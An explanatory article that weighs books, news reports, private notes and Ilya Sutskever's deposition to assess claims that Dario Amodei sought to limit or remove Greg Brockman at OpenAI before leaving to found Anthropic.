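# The reported conflict between Dario Amodei and Greg Brockman at OpenAI before Anthropic was founded

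## The people, their jobs and the four claims

Dario Amodei and Greg Brockman worked together at OpenAI, the San Francisco laboratory that later released ChatGPT, from 2016 until around the end of 2020. Brockman was one of its founders, and Amodei came to lead much of its research. Amodei left with his sister, Daniela Amodei, and a group of colleagues, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's chief competitors. Most accounts say the group left over safety, because they thought OpenAI gave too little weight to the dangers of the systems it was building. Benjamin Mann, who went with them, said in an interview, *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025), that safety "wasn't the top priority there".

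Alongside that explanation runs a more personal one, which two books of 2025, Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* and Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, brought to a wide readership. In this version Amodei tried to limit Brockman's role at OpenAI before he left. People who retell it tend to shorten it to something like "Amodei wanted Brockman out", and the short form runs together four separate claims:

1. Amodei kept Brockman off the language project, OpenAI's work on large language models, which began with the research of Alec Radford and produced the GPT series.
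2. Amodei asked that Brockman not be in charge at OpenAI.
3. Amodei wanted Brockman fired.
4. Amodei refused to stay at OpenAI and work with Brockman.

Keeping a colleague off a project is a routine staffing decision for a head of research, and the colleague keeps his title, salary and other work. Asking that he not be in charge goes further, because it concerns who runs the organisation, but he would still have a place there.

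Amodei could not have fired Brockman himself, because Brockman sat on OpenAI's board of directors and Amodei did not. The claim about firing can only mean that Amodei wanted Brockman dismissed or that he urged someone with the power to do it, and a private wish would leave far less evidence than a request.

Someone who refuses to work with a colleague is setting a condition on his own employment. This affects the colleague's job only if the boss decides to meet the condition. But "I can't work with him" and "get rid of him" may sound similar to a chief executive who hopes to keep both people, and a retelling could turn one into the other.

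The claims also concern different years. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, in a 2026 Wall Street Journal article that To Vima republished, dated the request about who would be in charge to early 2018 and the refusal to work with Brockman to near the end of 2020. They also reported the exclusion from the language project, but not that Amodei sought Brockman's dismissal.

### Titles and dates

Brockman came to OpenAI from the payments company Stripe, where he had been chief technology officer. OpenAI (2015) gave him the same post in its founding announcement of December 11, 2015. By March 2019 he was also chairman of the board, according to OpenAI's (2019) list of directors. He became president, his current title, in May 2022, after the reported dispute. Altman (2022) called it "a new role" in *OpenAI leadership team update*.

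Ilya Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher OpenAI hired from Google, started as research director and later became chief scientist. Hagey and Jin already call him chief scientist in their account of 2017. He and Brockman managed the laboratory in its first years, so they appear together in much of what follows. In 2023, long after Amodei had left, Sutskever wrote a memo about Sam Altman to OpenAI's independent directors.

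Altman was running Y Combinator, a firm that funds and trains young startups, when OpenAI began. He and Elon Musk were OpenAI's co-chairs. The next part of this history depends on when Altman became chief executive, so that date needs some care.

Dario Amodei has a doctorate in biophysics and was an AI researcher at Google in 2015, when Brockman tried and failed to recruit him for OpenAI's founding team. According to Hagey and Jin in To Vima, he joined in mid-2016, impressed by the people OpenAI had gathered. He was research director when the argument over the language project broke out, and became vice president of research in late 2019. He still held that post when OpenAI (2020) announced his departure on December 29, 2020. In the announcement, OpenAI describes his time there as "nearly five years", while Altman thanks him for four and a half, which fits a start in mid-2016.

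Brockman had known Daniela Amodei at Stripe and recruited her to OpenAI. Accounts differ most about her job. Hagey and Jin have her working on engineering management and recruiting, and then leading the language project jointly with Radford. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) describes her as OpenAI's former vice president of safety and policy. These descriptions are compatible if they refer to different times. She was joint leader of the language project during the dispute, when her brother was still research director, and a report on her departure would naturally give her last title. A post in safety and policy did not cut her off from the models, since Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) says that both siblings worked on GPT-3. She became president of Anthropic and her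 brother chief executive, as the company stated when it announced its first large funding round (Anthropic, 2021).

Radford was a researcher, and OpenAI did not list him among its officers or directors in 2015 or 2019. He was important because the language project grew out of his experiments, so it mattered a good deal whether he was willing to work with someone.

### Who could decide what

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and named no chief executive at its launch. Brockman and Sutskever ran it from day to day. The co-chairs, Musk and Altman, had other organisations to manage and came in about once a week. This was the arrangement for Amodei's first year and a half there.

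That arrangement came under strain in 2017, when the founders discussed turning OpenAI into a for-profit company and had to settle who would control it. According to a timeline OpenAI later published, Musk demanded majority ownership, full control and the post of chief executive, and the others turned him down in September. OpenAI published the timeline while fighting Musk's lawsuit, so it had reason to choose dates that suited its case. Fortune (2026), reporting on the trial, noted that Altman had also sought the top job in those years.

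In early 2018 Musk told Altman that OpenAI had fallen hopelessly behind Google and offered to run it himself. Semafor's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* (2023), which draws on eight people familiar with the events, says that Brockman was among those who opposed him. On February 20, 2018, OpenAI (2018) announced that Musk would leave the board, citing a possible conflict of interest with his car company, Tesla.

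Altman then took over the leadership in practice. He seems to have become chief executive later, although accounts commonly date the title to this point. Tax documents cited by Semafor show that he added the title of president in 2018. VentureBeat reported in March 2019 that he would serve as chief executive of OpenAI LP, the new company OpenAI had set up to take money from investors. The practical date matters more for the four claims, because from early 2018 Altman was the person who could hear Amodei's complaints about Brockman and make promises in reply.

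He could not make them freely. After Musk left, the board had four members: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Holden Karnofsky, the founder of a philanthropy with a strong interest in the risks of AI. Brockman and Sutskever were the managers whose authority was in question. Karnofsky was Daniela Amodei's husband and had shared a house in San Francisco with her and Dario. A formal vote to remove Brockman from his position would have gone to this small board, with Brockman on it. The board had grown to eight by March 2019, and all four men were still members.

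Amodei held no board seat, but as research director he had a strong say in who worked on what, and he and Sutskever together set the direction of research. In November 2019 Altman wrote to the board that Amodei would report directly to him. Brockman had higher formal standing as a founder and director, but Amodei had more control over what was becoming the company's most valuable work.

### What GPT-2 and GPT-3 were

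A language model is a program trained on an enormous quantity of writing to predict the next word of a text. To predict well, it has to learn a good deal about grammar, facts and style. It can then write by adding one predicted word after another. GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer". The transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017, made it practical to train such models on far more text than before.

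Radford's first GPT, in 2018, drew little notice outside the field. GPT-2 followed in 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. It could continue a passage in fluent prose, write rough summaries and answer some questions, though it was trained only to predict text. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many. It could often do a new task correctly after a user showed it a few examples.

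Most of the gain came from making the models larger, which required more chips. Researchers at the time considered a training run large if it used a few dozen chips. Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand in a supercomputer that Microsoft was about to supply. Whoever led the language project therefore had first call on chips, the scarcest resource at OpenAI, which was also paying for work on robotics and video games.

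The project also brought in customers. Shortly after GPT-3 appeared, OpenAI launched its first commercial product, a service that let outside programmers send text to its models and get text back. OpenAI singled out GPT-2 and GPT-3 when it thanked Amodei for his work, and a June 2026 Reuters article, BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), still describes him as one of the people responsible for the core technology behind ChatGPT.

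Hagey and Jin do not date the argument over Brockman's place on the project, but Amodei was research director at the time, so it must have come before his promotion in late 2019, and therefore before GPT-3. Many people at OpenAI still doubted that language models would achieve much. Brockman wanted to join a promising line of research, and neither he nor Amodei could have known that it would become the main business of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

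### Chronology

- December 2015: OpenAI launches as a nonprofit, with pledges of $1 billion from Musk, Altman, Brockman and other donors.
- Mid-2016: Dario Amodei joins from Google.
- September 2017: the other founders reject Musk's terms for a for-profit company.
- Autumn 2017: OpenAI's leaders discuss the Countries plan, a fundraising idea that involved governments and future artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Those involved disagree about what exactly the plan was.
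- February 2018: Musk leaves the board and Altman takes over the leadership.
- February 2019: OpenAI announces GPT-2.
- March 2019: OpenAI creates OpenAI LP, which caps the returns that investors can earn. It has about 100 employees, up from about 60 in 2017.
- July 2019: Microsoft invests $1 billion, and goes on to build the computers on which OpenAI trains its larger models.
- November 2019: Altman informs the board of Amodei's new position as vice president of research.
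- May 2020: OpenAI introduces GPT-3, and its first commercial product follows soon after.
- December 2020: OpenAI's staff learn at a meeting that Amodei is leaving, and the company makes the news public on December 29.
- Early 2021: the group founds Anthropic.
- May 2021: Anthropic announces that it has raised $124 million.

### How many people left

OpenAI's announcement mentioned Amodei and "a handful" of colleagues. Five months later, AI Business counted eleven people (the siblings and at least nine others). Hagey and Jin give the siblings and "nearly a dozen other employees". More recent articles, including The Week's *Anthropic’s multibillionaire founders* (2026), often put the number at seven.

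Most of the disagreement disappears when founders are counted separately from other employees. Seven is the number of founders. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the same number from the papers Anthropic filed in October 2026 for its initial public offering, which show seven co-founders holding about 240 million shares each. The larger figures include everyone who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in its first months, whether founders or not.

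The number of founders is a little uncertain because of Mann. The filing doesn't list him among the founders who will control the company's votes, but *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it was "still fair" to call him a cofounder, which would make eight. The larger figures, "at least nine" others and "nearly a dozen", can both be right, because the first is a minimum and the second an estimate. The departures also ran from December 2020 into early 2021, so a count from the week of OpenAI's announcement was bound to be lower than one from the following summer.

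## What reporters learned from interviews

Hagey's *The Optimist* and Hao's *Empire of AI* came out on the same day in May 2025, and people often cite them together for the story of Amodei and Brockman. *The Optimist* is a biography of Sam Altman that begins with his childhood in St. Louis and draws on more than two hundred interviews, according to its publisher, W. W. Norton. *Empire of AI* covers OpenAI as a company and its effects on the rest of the world. Hao's Atlantic article adapted from the book drew on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees, according to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*.

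### Hao on the split

Hao calls the split "The Divorce". In her tenth chapter, *Gods and Demons*, she attributes it partly to a disagreement over how seriously to take the possibility that AI could devastate civilisation, and partly to Amodei's objections to Altman's conduct. Amodei thought that Altman had not been open about the deal with Microsoft, and that he told people whatever would win their agreement, so they discovered too late that he had misled them. Amodei considered this immoral and dangerous in someone building such a technology, though it might have been only irritating in an ordinary executive. Hao does not name Brockman here, so he can only be one of the "other OpenAI executives" who, with Altman, took the danger less seriously.

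In another passage, Brockman sides with Amodei. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reprints long excerpts from Hao's book, including her account of the plan to train GPT-3 on ten thousand chips at once. Many researchers doubted that it would work, and some wanted to scale up the models more gradually. Amodei insisted, and Sutskever, Altman and Brockman backed him. Brockman did so because he wanted to keep raising the company's profile.

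This doesn't contradict Hagey's reporting, because an executive can support a project that he is not allowed to work on. But neither passage shows Amodei trying to limit Brockman's role, so a writer who cites *Empire of AI* for that claim would need a different page.

### Hagey's sources

The detailed account of the quarrel between Amodei and Brockman is the Wall Street Journal article by Hagey and Berber Jin, republished in To Vima. *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry* (Harvey, 2026) reported the article's findings in eWeek at the end of March 2026, when the article was new. *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* (Al-Sibai, 2025) describes the prepublication extract from *The Optimist* as covering the board's firing of Altman in November 2023, three years after the split.

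Hagey and Jin interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to the leaders, but name none of them as sources. They say many of the details had not been published before, so a detail in the 2026 article may not be in the 2025 book.

Hagey reported both the book and the article, and she probably interviewed some of the same people for each, so the two don't count as independent sources. Other outlets' reporting is more independent, but perhaps less than it looks. OpenAI was still small, and only a few of its employees were present when its leaders argued about one another. Reporters have to rely on those few, or on people they later told. Most of them now have a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic, and both companies were heading for a stock-market listing when Hagey and Jin's article came out.

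The episodes vary a good deal in how many people could have known about them firsthand, which is useful to consider when sources are anonymous.

### The group house and the staff cuts

The earliest disagreement in the account happened before Amodei worked at OpenAI. Brockman often came by the house that Amodei shared with his sister and Karnofsky, and one day in early 2016 the three men debated the right way to build AI. Brockman argued that if the technology was going to change everyone's life, its makers had to tell all 300 million Americans what was coming. Amodei and Karnofsky doubted it was wise to broadcast the boldest predictions. Amodei said it would be better to tell the government first about a subject as sensitive as the speed of AI progress.

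Brockman left the conversation believing that they didn't want the public to know. Hagey and Jin write that years later he saw the exchange as an example of a basic difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. Only three people took part in the conversation, and the article gives Brockman's interpretation of it, so the story may well come from him or from someone he told. The article also appeared ten years after the conversation, and Brockman and Amodei had been competitors for five of those years. The disagreement did not stop Amodei from joining OpenAI a few months later, where he stayed up late with Brockman training AI programs to play video games.

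The staff cuts of 2017 did more harm. Universe, an early OpenAI project to train AI agents to play games and use computers as people do, was going badly. Musk, then OpenAI's main funder, asked Brockman and Sutskever for a spreadsheet listing each employee's contributions. OpenAI then dismissed six to twelve of its 60 employees, one of whom later co-founded Anthropic. Amodei was horrified to see colleagues go one by one and thought it needlessly cruel.

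A layoff this large in such a small office had dozens of witnesses, so there is little reason to doubt it happened. It is less clear how much Brockman was to blame. Musk demanded it, and Hagey and Jin do not say who chose the people to lay off. But Brockman and Sutskever were the managers, and the staff seem to have held them responsible. That autumn Brockman also took up the Countries plan, which appalled Amodei so much that he considered quitting.

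### Altman's promises in 2018

When Musk left in early 2018, Altman met Amodei to discuss the leadership. According to Hagey and Jin, Altman and Amodei agreed that employees had no faith in Brockman and Sutskever after the layoffs. Amodei said he would stay if Altman promised that the two would not be in charge, and Altman promised.

People who say that Amodei asked for Brockman not to be in charge are usually referring to this meeting. They tend to leave out that the request applied equally to Sutskever, and that Altman shared Amodei's view of the problem and stood to gain from the solution, since he was taking over the leadership himself. Amodei made the request as a condition for staying, much as he would in 2020, though in 2018 he was apparently willing to keep working alongside Brockman.

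Soon afterwards, at a meeting about who would report to whom, Brockman mentioned that Altman had told him and Sutskever they could fire Altman if they ever thought he was doing a bad job. Amodei felt that this conflicted with the promise he had received.

Altman could technically have kept both promises, since Brockman and Sutskever could give up running the laboratory and still have the right to remove its chief. But a chief will think hard before overruling two colleagues who can remove him. The right also gave them a power they lacked as directors, because their two votes on the four-member board were not a majority.

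Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported on the same arrangement in The New Yorker in April 2026. They interviewed more than a hundred people who had dealt with Altman firsthand, and Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) summarised the investigation on April 6. Farrow and Marantz write that after Musk's departure, Amodei and other researchers were frustrated under Brockman and Sutskever's leadership. Some staff found Brockman abrasive, and Sutskever was known as principled but disorganised. Altman assured some researchers that Brockman would have less authority as a manager. Without telling those researchers, he also agreed with Brockman and Sutskever that he would resign if both of them thought it necessary.

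All three men confirmed to The New Yorker that the pledge existed, but they differ over what it meant. Farrow and Marantz describe a trade in which Altman made the pledge in return for the title of chief executive. Altman disputes this and says he took the job only because others asked him to. Brockman calls the pledge informal and says that Altman offered it unprompted and that he and Sutskever objected.

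The promise to Amodei has weaker support. Hagey and Jin describe a conversation between two people but quote neither of them on it. Farrow and Marantz's version is milder, because a manager whose authority shrinks may still be in charge of something, and it mentions assurances to "some researchers" without naming Amodei. Still, the two accounts came out within about a week of each other, so neither pair of reporters is likely to have repeated the other, though an outsider can't tell whether they shared sources. Both accounts say that Altman told researchers one thing about Brockman's position and made Brockman a separate promise that the researchers did not know about.

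### The language project

By the time of the next quarrel, Daniela Amodei was leading the language project with Radford, and her brother Dario oversaw it as research director. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* reprints passages in which Hao explains his interest in the work. One of Dario Amodei's teams was developing a way to train AI systems on human judgments of their behaviour, starting with a simulated figure that learned to do backflips. He told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model good enough to hold a meaningful conversation about human values, and Radford's first GPT was too limited for that. To build a larger one together, Radford gathered more text, and Amodei and other safety researchers trained bigger and bigger models on it.

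Brockman wanted a role in this work too. Hagey and Jin report that Dario Amodei "wanted him nowhere near it". Brockman appealed to Altman, who lobbied Amodei to let him join. Daniela Amodei told Brockman he couldn't join. When Altman asked her whether there was any way to make it work, she offered to stop leading the project rather than have Brockman on it. Altman asked her to stay and said he would find another solution.

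At a staff meeting, Dario Amodei then listed many reasons for keeping Brockman off the project, including that Radford didn't want to work with him. Radford was mortified, because he felt that the executives were using his preferences in their own dispute. Altman and Brockman eventually agreed, reluctantly, that Brockman would stay off the project.

Hagey and Jin support this claim in more detail than the other three. They describe several conversations and a decision. Part of the quarrel took place in front of staff, so more people could confirm or deny it than could speak about Altman's private promise. Others besides Amodei shaped the decision. His sister independently refused and was willing to lose her position over it, and Altman and Brockman both gave in.

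It is less clear why the Amodeis objected so strongly. Of the "numerous reasons", the article gives only the one about Radford, and only at second hand. Radford's embarrassment suggests that his preference was real, since he seems to have minded how Amodei used it, and the article does not say that he denied it. He may have disliked Brockman's way of working, as some others at OpenAI did, or simply preferred a small team. Nothing in Hagey and Jin's account of this quarrel shows that it was about safety.

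### When the dispute took place

Retellings often move the quarrel to a later, more famous model. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's tobacco industry approach*, which draws on the Journal article, links it to GPT-2 and GPT-3 and says Amodei tried to minimize Brockman's influence on that work. In other versions, he kept Brockman off GPT-3. Hagey and Jin's article has enough clues to narrow down the date.

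The quarrel must have begun between 2018 and November 2019. It broke out after Radford had laid the groundwork for the GPT series and Daniela Amodei had joined OpenAI in 2018, but before her brother Dario's promotion in November 2019.

That leaves almost two years, with the planning of GPT-3 near the end. Hao places Amodei's proposal to use the whole supercomputer after April 2019, when OpenAI showed Bill Gates an enlarged GPT-2, and Amodei was promoted soon after the other leaders had backed the proposal. So an argument about early work on GPT-3 is just possible, but an earlier date fits better. Hagey and Jin call the language models a "new direction of research" at the time of the quarrel, which suits the months between Radford's first GPT in 2018 and the announcement of GPT-2 in February 2019. By the summer of 2019 the direction was no longer new. The order of their article is a poor guide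 to the date, because although it describes the quarrel before the launch of GPT-2, it jumps back to 2018 shortly afterwards.

"Kept off GPT-3" may still be true in a looser sense, if the ban on Brockman continued as the project moved from one model to the next. Hagey and Jin do not say how long the ban lasted. But the phrase is misleading about the stakes, because it suggests that Amodei shut a founder out of a proven success.

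### Credit and rank

Apart from the friction between the two men over who worked on what, Amodei felt that he got too little recognition, and he complained that Altman played down his contribution. He was annoyed that Brockman discussed OpenAI's charter, its 2018 statement of principles, on a podcast when Amodei had contributed more to it. Also in 2018, Brockman asked him to check a fact on a slide. Amodei asked who the slides were for and learned that Brockman and Altman were about to meet Barack Obama. He was angry that nobody had told him about the meeting.

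The terms of the promotion Amodei asked for in 2019 reflected these complaints. In an email to the board, as Hagey and Jin describe it, Altman promised Amodei the same treatment in publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, Amodei was to stop disparaging projects he didn't believe in but colleagues wanted to pursue. This condition suggests that colleagues also had grievances against him, and that Altman thought them serious enough to mention to the board.

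The peace ended a few months later, when Altman accused the Amodeis of plotting against him, which they denied. By March 2020 relations among the executives were so bad that Altman asked them to write reviews of one another. Brockman wrote a long review accusing Daniela Amodei of abusing her power by creating bureaucratic procedures to get her own way. He had first shown it to Altman, who called it "tough but fair". Daniela answered at length, point by point, and the fight became so heated that Brockman offered to withdraw the review.

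Daniela Amodei had helped keep Brockman off the language project, but Hagey and Jin don't describe his review of her as revenge. The review does show that each side tried to limit the other's power, and that Brockman was in conflict with both siblings. Accounts of a feud between two men tend to leave her out, although she refused Brockman to his face and was the subject of his harshest reported criticism.

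### Amodei's last conditions

In late 2020, a group formed around Dario Amodei to start a company, and Daniela Amodei eventually led the negotiations with OpenAI over their exit. Altman went to Dario's house to ask him to stay. According to Hagey and Jin, Dario said that he would accept nothing less than reporting directly to the board, and that he couldn't work with Brockman.

In their account, the plan to leave came before Altman's visit. If that order is right, Amodei already had somewhere else to go when he set his terms, and he may not have expected Altman to meet them. The terms are therefore weak evidence that he would have stayed if Brockman had left.

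The demand about the board concerned Altman more than Brockman. Amodei had reported to Altman for a year, and reporting to the board instead would have ended that, which fits Hao's explanation of the split. Brockman chaired the board, however, so Amodei could hardly report to it and have nothing to do with Brockman, his other condition, unless Brockman gave up his seat or at least stood aside. A listener could have concluded that Amodei wanted Brockman gone, and the claim that he wanted Brockman fired may have started this way. But Hagey and Jin do not report that Amodei himself concluded Brockman had to go or said so to Altman.

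The conversation at the house, like the promise of 2018, was between two people, and the article does not identify the source for it. In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei also wrote a memo in which he distinguished companies that hope to improve the world by selling products from companies that do safety research and address the dangers and opportunities of AGI for the public good. He counted OpenAI in the first group. He wrote that the best mixture would be 75% public good and 25% market.

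## What the documents and sworn testimony say

The strongest evidence that Amodei wanted Brockman fired comes from Ilya Sutskever's sworn pretrial testimony. Lawyers deposed him on October 1, 2025, for Musk v. OpenAI, Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, OpenAI and others. Late in the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked him about the 52-page memo on Altman that he had sent to the company's independent directors in 2023.

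The memo lists "Dario versus Greg, Ilya" under the title "Pitting People Against Each Other". Eddy read out its complaint that Altman had taken no firm position on Amodei "wanting to run all of research at OpenAI" and "to have Greg fired". She asked Sutskever why he blamed Altman for something Amodei had done. He replied that he had faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Amodei's conditions. He said he did not know precisely what the conditions were, but his overall sense was that they were unfair and that Altman should have rejected them outright.

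### How much Sutskever knew

If the entry is accurate, Altman had heard that Amodei wanted Brockman gone and failed to take a position, so Amodei did more than wish for it privately. Sutskever also had no obvious reason to invent the demand. He wrote the memo because he thought the directors should dismiss Altman, and he mentioned Amodei's wishes only as background to one example.

Sutskever wrote the memo almost three years after the split, and he may have been repeating someone else's account. He testified that most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. The entry just above the one on Brockman describes a conflict between Murati and Daniela Amodei. Eddy asked who had told him about that conflict, and he said Murati. Eddy did not ask who had told him about Brockman. Sutskever was one of OpenAI's leaders during the dispute and could have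 heard the demand himself, but then he would probably have known more about the conditions.

Sutskever had been careless with other secondhand information. He included a claim in the memo about how Brockman had left Stripe on Murati's word, without checking it with Brockman. He also thought he knew where Altman stood on a safety review of one of OpenAI's models, but later realised he had only heard about it from Murati. He testified that the experience taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" and that he now treated secondhand knowledge as a reason to investigate further. The memo suggested people for the directors to talk to. On the page after the entry about Amodei, it named Peter Welinder, a colleague, as a witness, but the testimony leaves unclear what Welinder had witnessed. Sutskever knew of no director who had spoken to Welinder.

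The entry's title shows that Sutskever was also a party to the quarrel. As chief scientist, he would have lost much of his authority if Amodei had taken over all of research, so he was hardly a neutral judge of whether the conditions were fair. By the time of the deposition he had left to start his own AI company, but he still had a financial stake in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his lawyers. Eddy's questions also served OpenAI, because the memo would look less damaging to Altman if some of its complaints turned out to be about other people's behaviour.

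This testimony doesn't establish when the demand was made, and there are at least three possibilities. The pairing of Brockman with Sutskever would fit early 2018, when Amodei wanted a promise that neither would be in charge. Wanting to run all of research would fit 2019, when he asked to become vice president of research. Sutskever's word "conditions" would fit late 2020, when Altman was trying to persuade Amodei to stay.

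The 2020 date is hard to reconcile with the final terms that Hagey and Jin report in To Vima. Those terms were a direct line to the board and no work with Brockman, and included neither a dismissal nor control of all research. Kevin Roose, who interviewed more than 150 people for a book on the pursuit of AGI, described the negotiations again in The Atlantic in September 2026. According to a Chinese summary of that article by 龙, *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, Amodei's terms included a veto for the safety team over new products, and he expected Altman to refuse but hoped the demands would push him into a compromise.

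These lists overlap so little that neither is likely to be complete, and Amodei may have made a demand that neither includes. But a demand to fire OpenAI's co-founder and chairman would have been the most dramatic of the terms, and a reporter who knew of it would have had good reason to print it. Either Amodei made the demand in an earlier year, the reporters' sources did not know about it, or Sutskever had heard a harsher version of what Amodei said.

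### The mistaken date of 2023

Some summaries of the deposition mention the demand alongside the November 2023 merger talks between OpenAI and Anthropic, as if Amodei had made Brockman's dismissal a condition of the merger. This mistake probably arose because the two subjects are only a page or two apart in the transcript.

Sutskever testified that the talks took place on the weekend after the board removed Altman. The proposal was for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He remembered a call with both Amodeis in which Anthropic's side was excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles. The talks ended very quickly. Sutskever was unhappy about the proposal and said the other directors were much more supportive.

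The demand described in Sutskever's memo cannot have been made during the 2023 merger talks, because he sent the memo before the board fired Altman, and the talks began after the firing. Such a demand would also have had little point that weekend, because Brockman had already lost his board seat and resigned from the company.

### Amodei's notes

Amodei kept private notes on his time at OpenAI under the heading "My Experience with OpenAI". Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reviewed them for their New Yorker investigation, along with other documents related to him, more than 200 pages in all. Amodei had not published the papers, but others in Silicon Valley had passed them around. Pixel Envy's *The New Yorker Profiles Sam Altman* quotes the reporters as saying that he "was continuing to assemble notes" while Sutskever was compiling his memos. Pixel Envy itself comments that the story sometimes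 resembles "a petty drama of infighting".

Private notes are useful here because the people involved had agreed to say little in public. According to 龙, they signed a mutual non-disparagement agreement when the group left. Amodei's notes were also probably written closer to the events than interviews from 2026. But they are one man's account of people he had come to distrust, and the heading suggests that he wrote at least some of them after he knew the outcome.

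The best-known detail about Brockman is that, according to the notes, he answered Amodei that he wanted "money and power". Brockman disputes this. The New Yorker reporters also draw on his 2017 diary, parts of which became public through Musk's lawsuit. In one entry, Brockman asked himself what it would take, financially, to get him to a billion dollars. He was evidently thinking about money that year, but the entry isn't about power and doesn't establish what he said to Amodei. Short extracts from 2017 can also mislead. In *the truth elon left out*, OpenAI accuses Musk of misrepresenting the written record and prints notes from a September 2017 call beside a passage from his court filing so that readers can compare them.

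According to 龙's summary of Roose's reporting, Amodei also thought Brockman was power-hungry and reckless, and that Altman was two-faced and manipulative. That would explain why he didn't want Brockman in charge, but it doesn't show that he asked for Brockman to be fired.

Altman seems to have been the larger target of Amodei's record-keeping. 龙 describes two occasions on which Amodei believed that Altman had misled him:

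- During the private test of GPT-3, Amodei asked for the list of approved customers. Altman sent him one, and Amodei later said he had found a longer list that Altman had never mentioned.
- During the negotiations over Microsoft's $1 billion investment, Amodei wanted to protect a promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a safer AGI project and help it instead. He thought that another organisation's purchase of OpenAI was the likeliest way to carry this out, so he insisted that Microsoft have no power to block one. Altman told him that Microsoft had refused. Amodei became convinced that Altman had given way to get the deal done, or had never raised the point, and had then lied about it.

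Brockman has no part in either episode as 龙 tells it.

### The plotting accusation

A few months after Dario Amodei's promotion in November 2019, Altman called him and Daniela Amodei into a conference room and, according to Hagey and Jin in To Vima, accused them of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. They denied it. Altman said another top executive had told him, so Daniela called in the executive, who said she had no idea what Altman was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the siblings began to shout at him.

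Farrow and Marantz draw on Amodei's notes to describe the same confrontation, and report that Altman remembers it differently. The two published versions may not be independent, since the notes were circulating and Hagey and Jin's sources could have read them. Both sides agree that Altman made an accusation but differ over what it was and how the meeting went.

Sutskever's memo opened by accusing Altman of "pitting his execs against one another". The meeting is an example of what he meant, because an executive denied making the accusation that Altman had just attributed to her. This makes Sutskever's complaint about Altman more believable, but it doesn't show whether Amodei asked for Brockman's dismissal.

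### The Countries plan

Amodei directly opposed Brockman in one document from the time, a December 2017 email to Brockman, Sutskever and other executives. In it, he objected to the Countries plan, the idea of raising money for OpenAI from governments.

OpenAI's founders had concluded that donations would not cover the cost of developing AGI. They discussed a for-profit company that year and also considered a partnership with an existing company, according to the court filing that OpenAI reprints in *the truth elon left out*.

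Amodei had hired an ethics and policy adviser, whom PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders against* identifies as Page Hedley. In the autumn of 2017, according to Hagey and Jin in To Vima, the adviser gave OpenAI's leaders a presentation on how a nonprofit laboratory could coordinate AI companies, and later bring them together with the US government, to achieve international coordination on advanced AI. The presentation gave Brockman the idea that OpenAI could sell AGI to governments. Amodei asked which ones, and Brockman named the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, because selling to all of them would avoid destabilising the world order. These include Russia and China, and Amodei thought that selling AGI to them was close to treason.

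In other accounts, the governments would compete with one another. Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*, a summary of the New Yorker investigation, says Brockman came up with the scheme in 2017 and that staff were horrified by the idea of setting governments against one another. According to PC Gamer's summary of the same investigation, OpenAI was to be like a nuclear weapon that world leaders would have to compete to invest in. OpenAI called this characterisation "ridiculous".

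Roose based his version on five people who knew about the plan. As 龙 summarises it, Brockman and Sutskever devised the plan and wanted to auction the rights to OpenAI's future AGI among the United States and other major powers. They reasoned that AGI would matter so much to national security that governments would eventually take it from private companies, so OpenAI might as well sell the rights early and use the money to build it. One person who heard the pitch compared it to a wild startup plan whose last step was that the government would pay.

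量子位's *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026), another summary of Roose's article, reports that the leaders first imagined a coalition of countries that would develop AGI together, share the benefits and manage the risks. In its account, they later considered having countries such as the United States, China and Russia pay to compete for priority in using it. If the plan did change this way, people who heard about it at different stages could honestly describe it differently.

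Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, gave an earlier version of the story publicly. Al-Sibai reports in *Puppet Masters* that he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI's leaders had planned a bidding war between the United States, China and Russia. Aschenbrenner joined the company long after 2017 and said he had heard the story "from multiple people". His account shows that the story was circulating inside OpenAI, but he has no first-hand knowledge of what Brockman proposed.

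OpenAI told The Atlantic, again according to 龙's summary, that it had briefly considered becoming an international collaboration but had never considered selling AGI to any country. This directly contradicts Hagey and Jin. It is easier to reconcile with the version involving priority access, since a government could have paid for that access without buying the technology itself. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Reportedly Considered Deals With China and Russia and Courted Kanye West* (2026) uses the looser words "deals" and "partnerships", which could cover either a sale or a joint project.

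Amodei's email is the best evidence in this argument because he wrote it at the time. He warned that the plan would intensify an arms race, might lead to human rights atrocities and would damage OpenAI's moral legitimacy, and he insisted that the company should work for the benefit of humanity. He is unlikely to have written this to the executives about a passing joke. But he opposed the plan, and his description of where it would lead is not a record of what Brockman and Sutskever intended. A written proposal from either of them would be better evidence of that.

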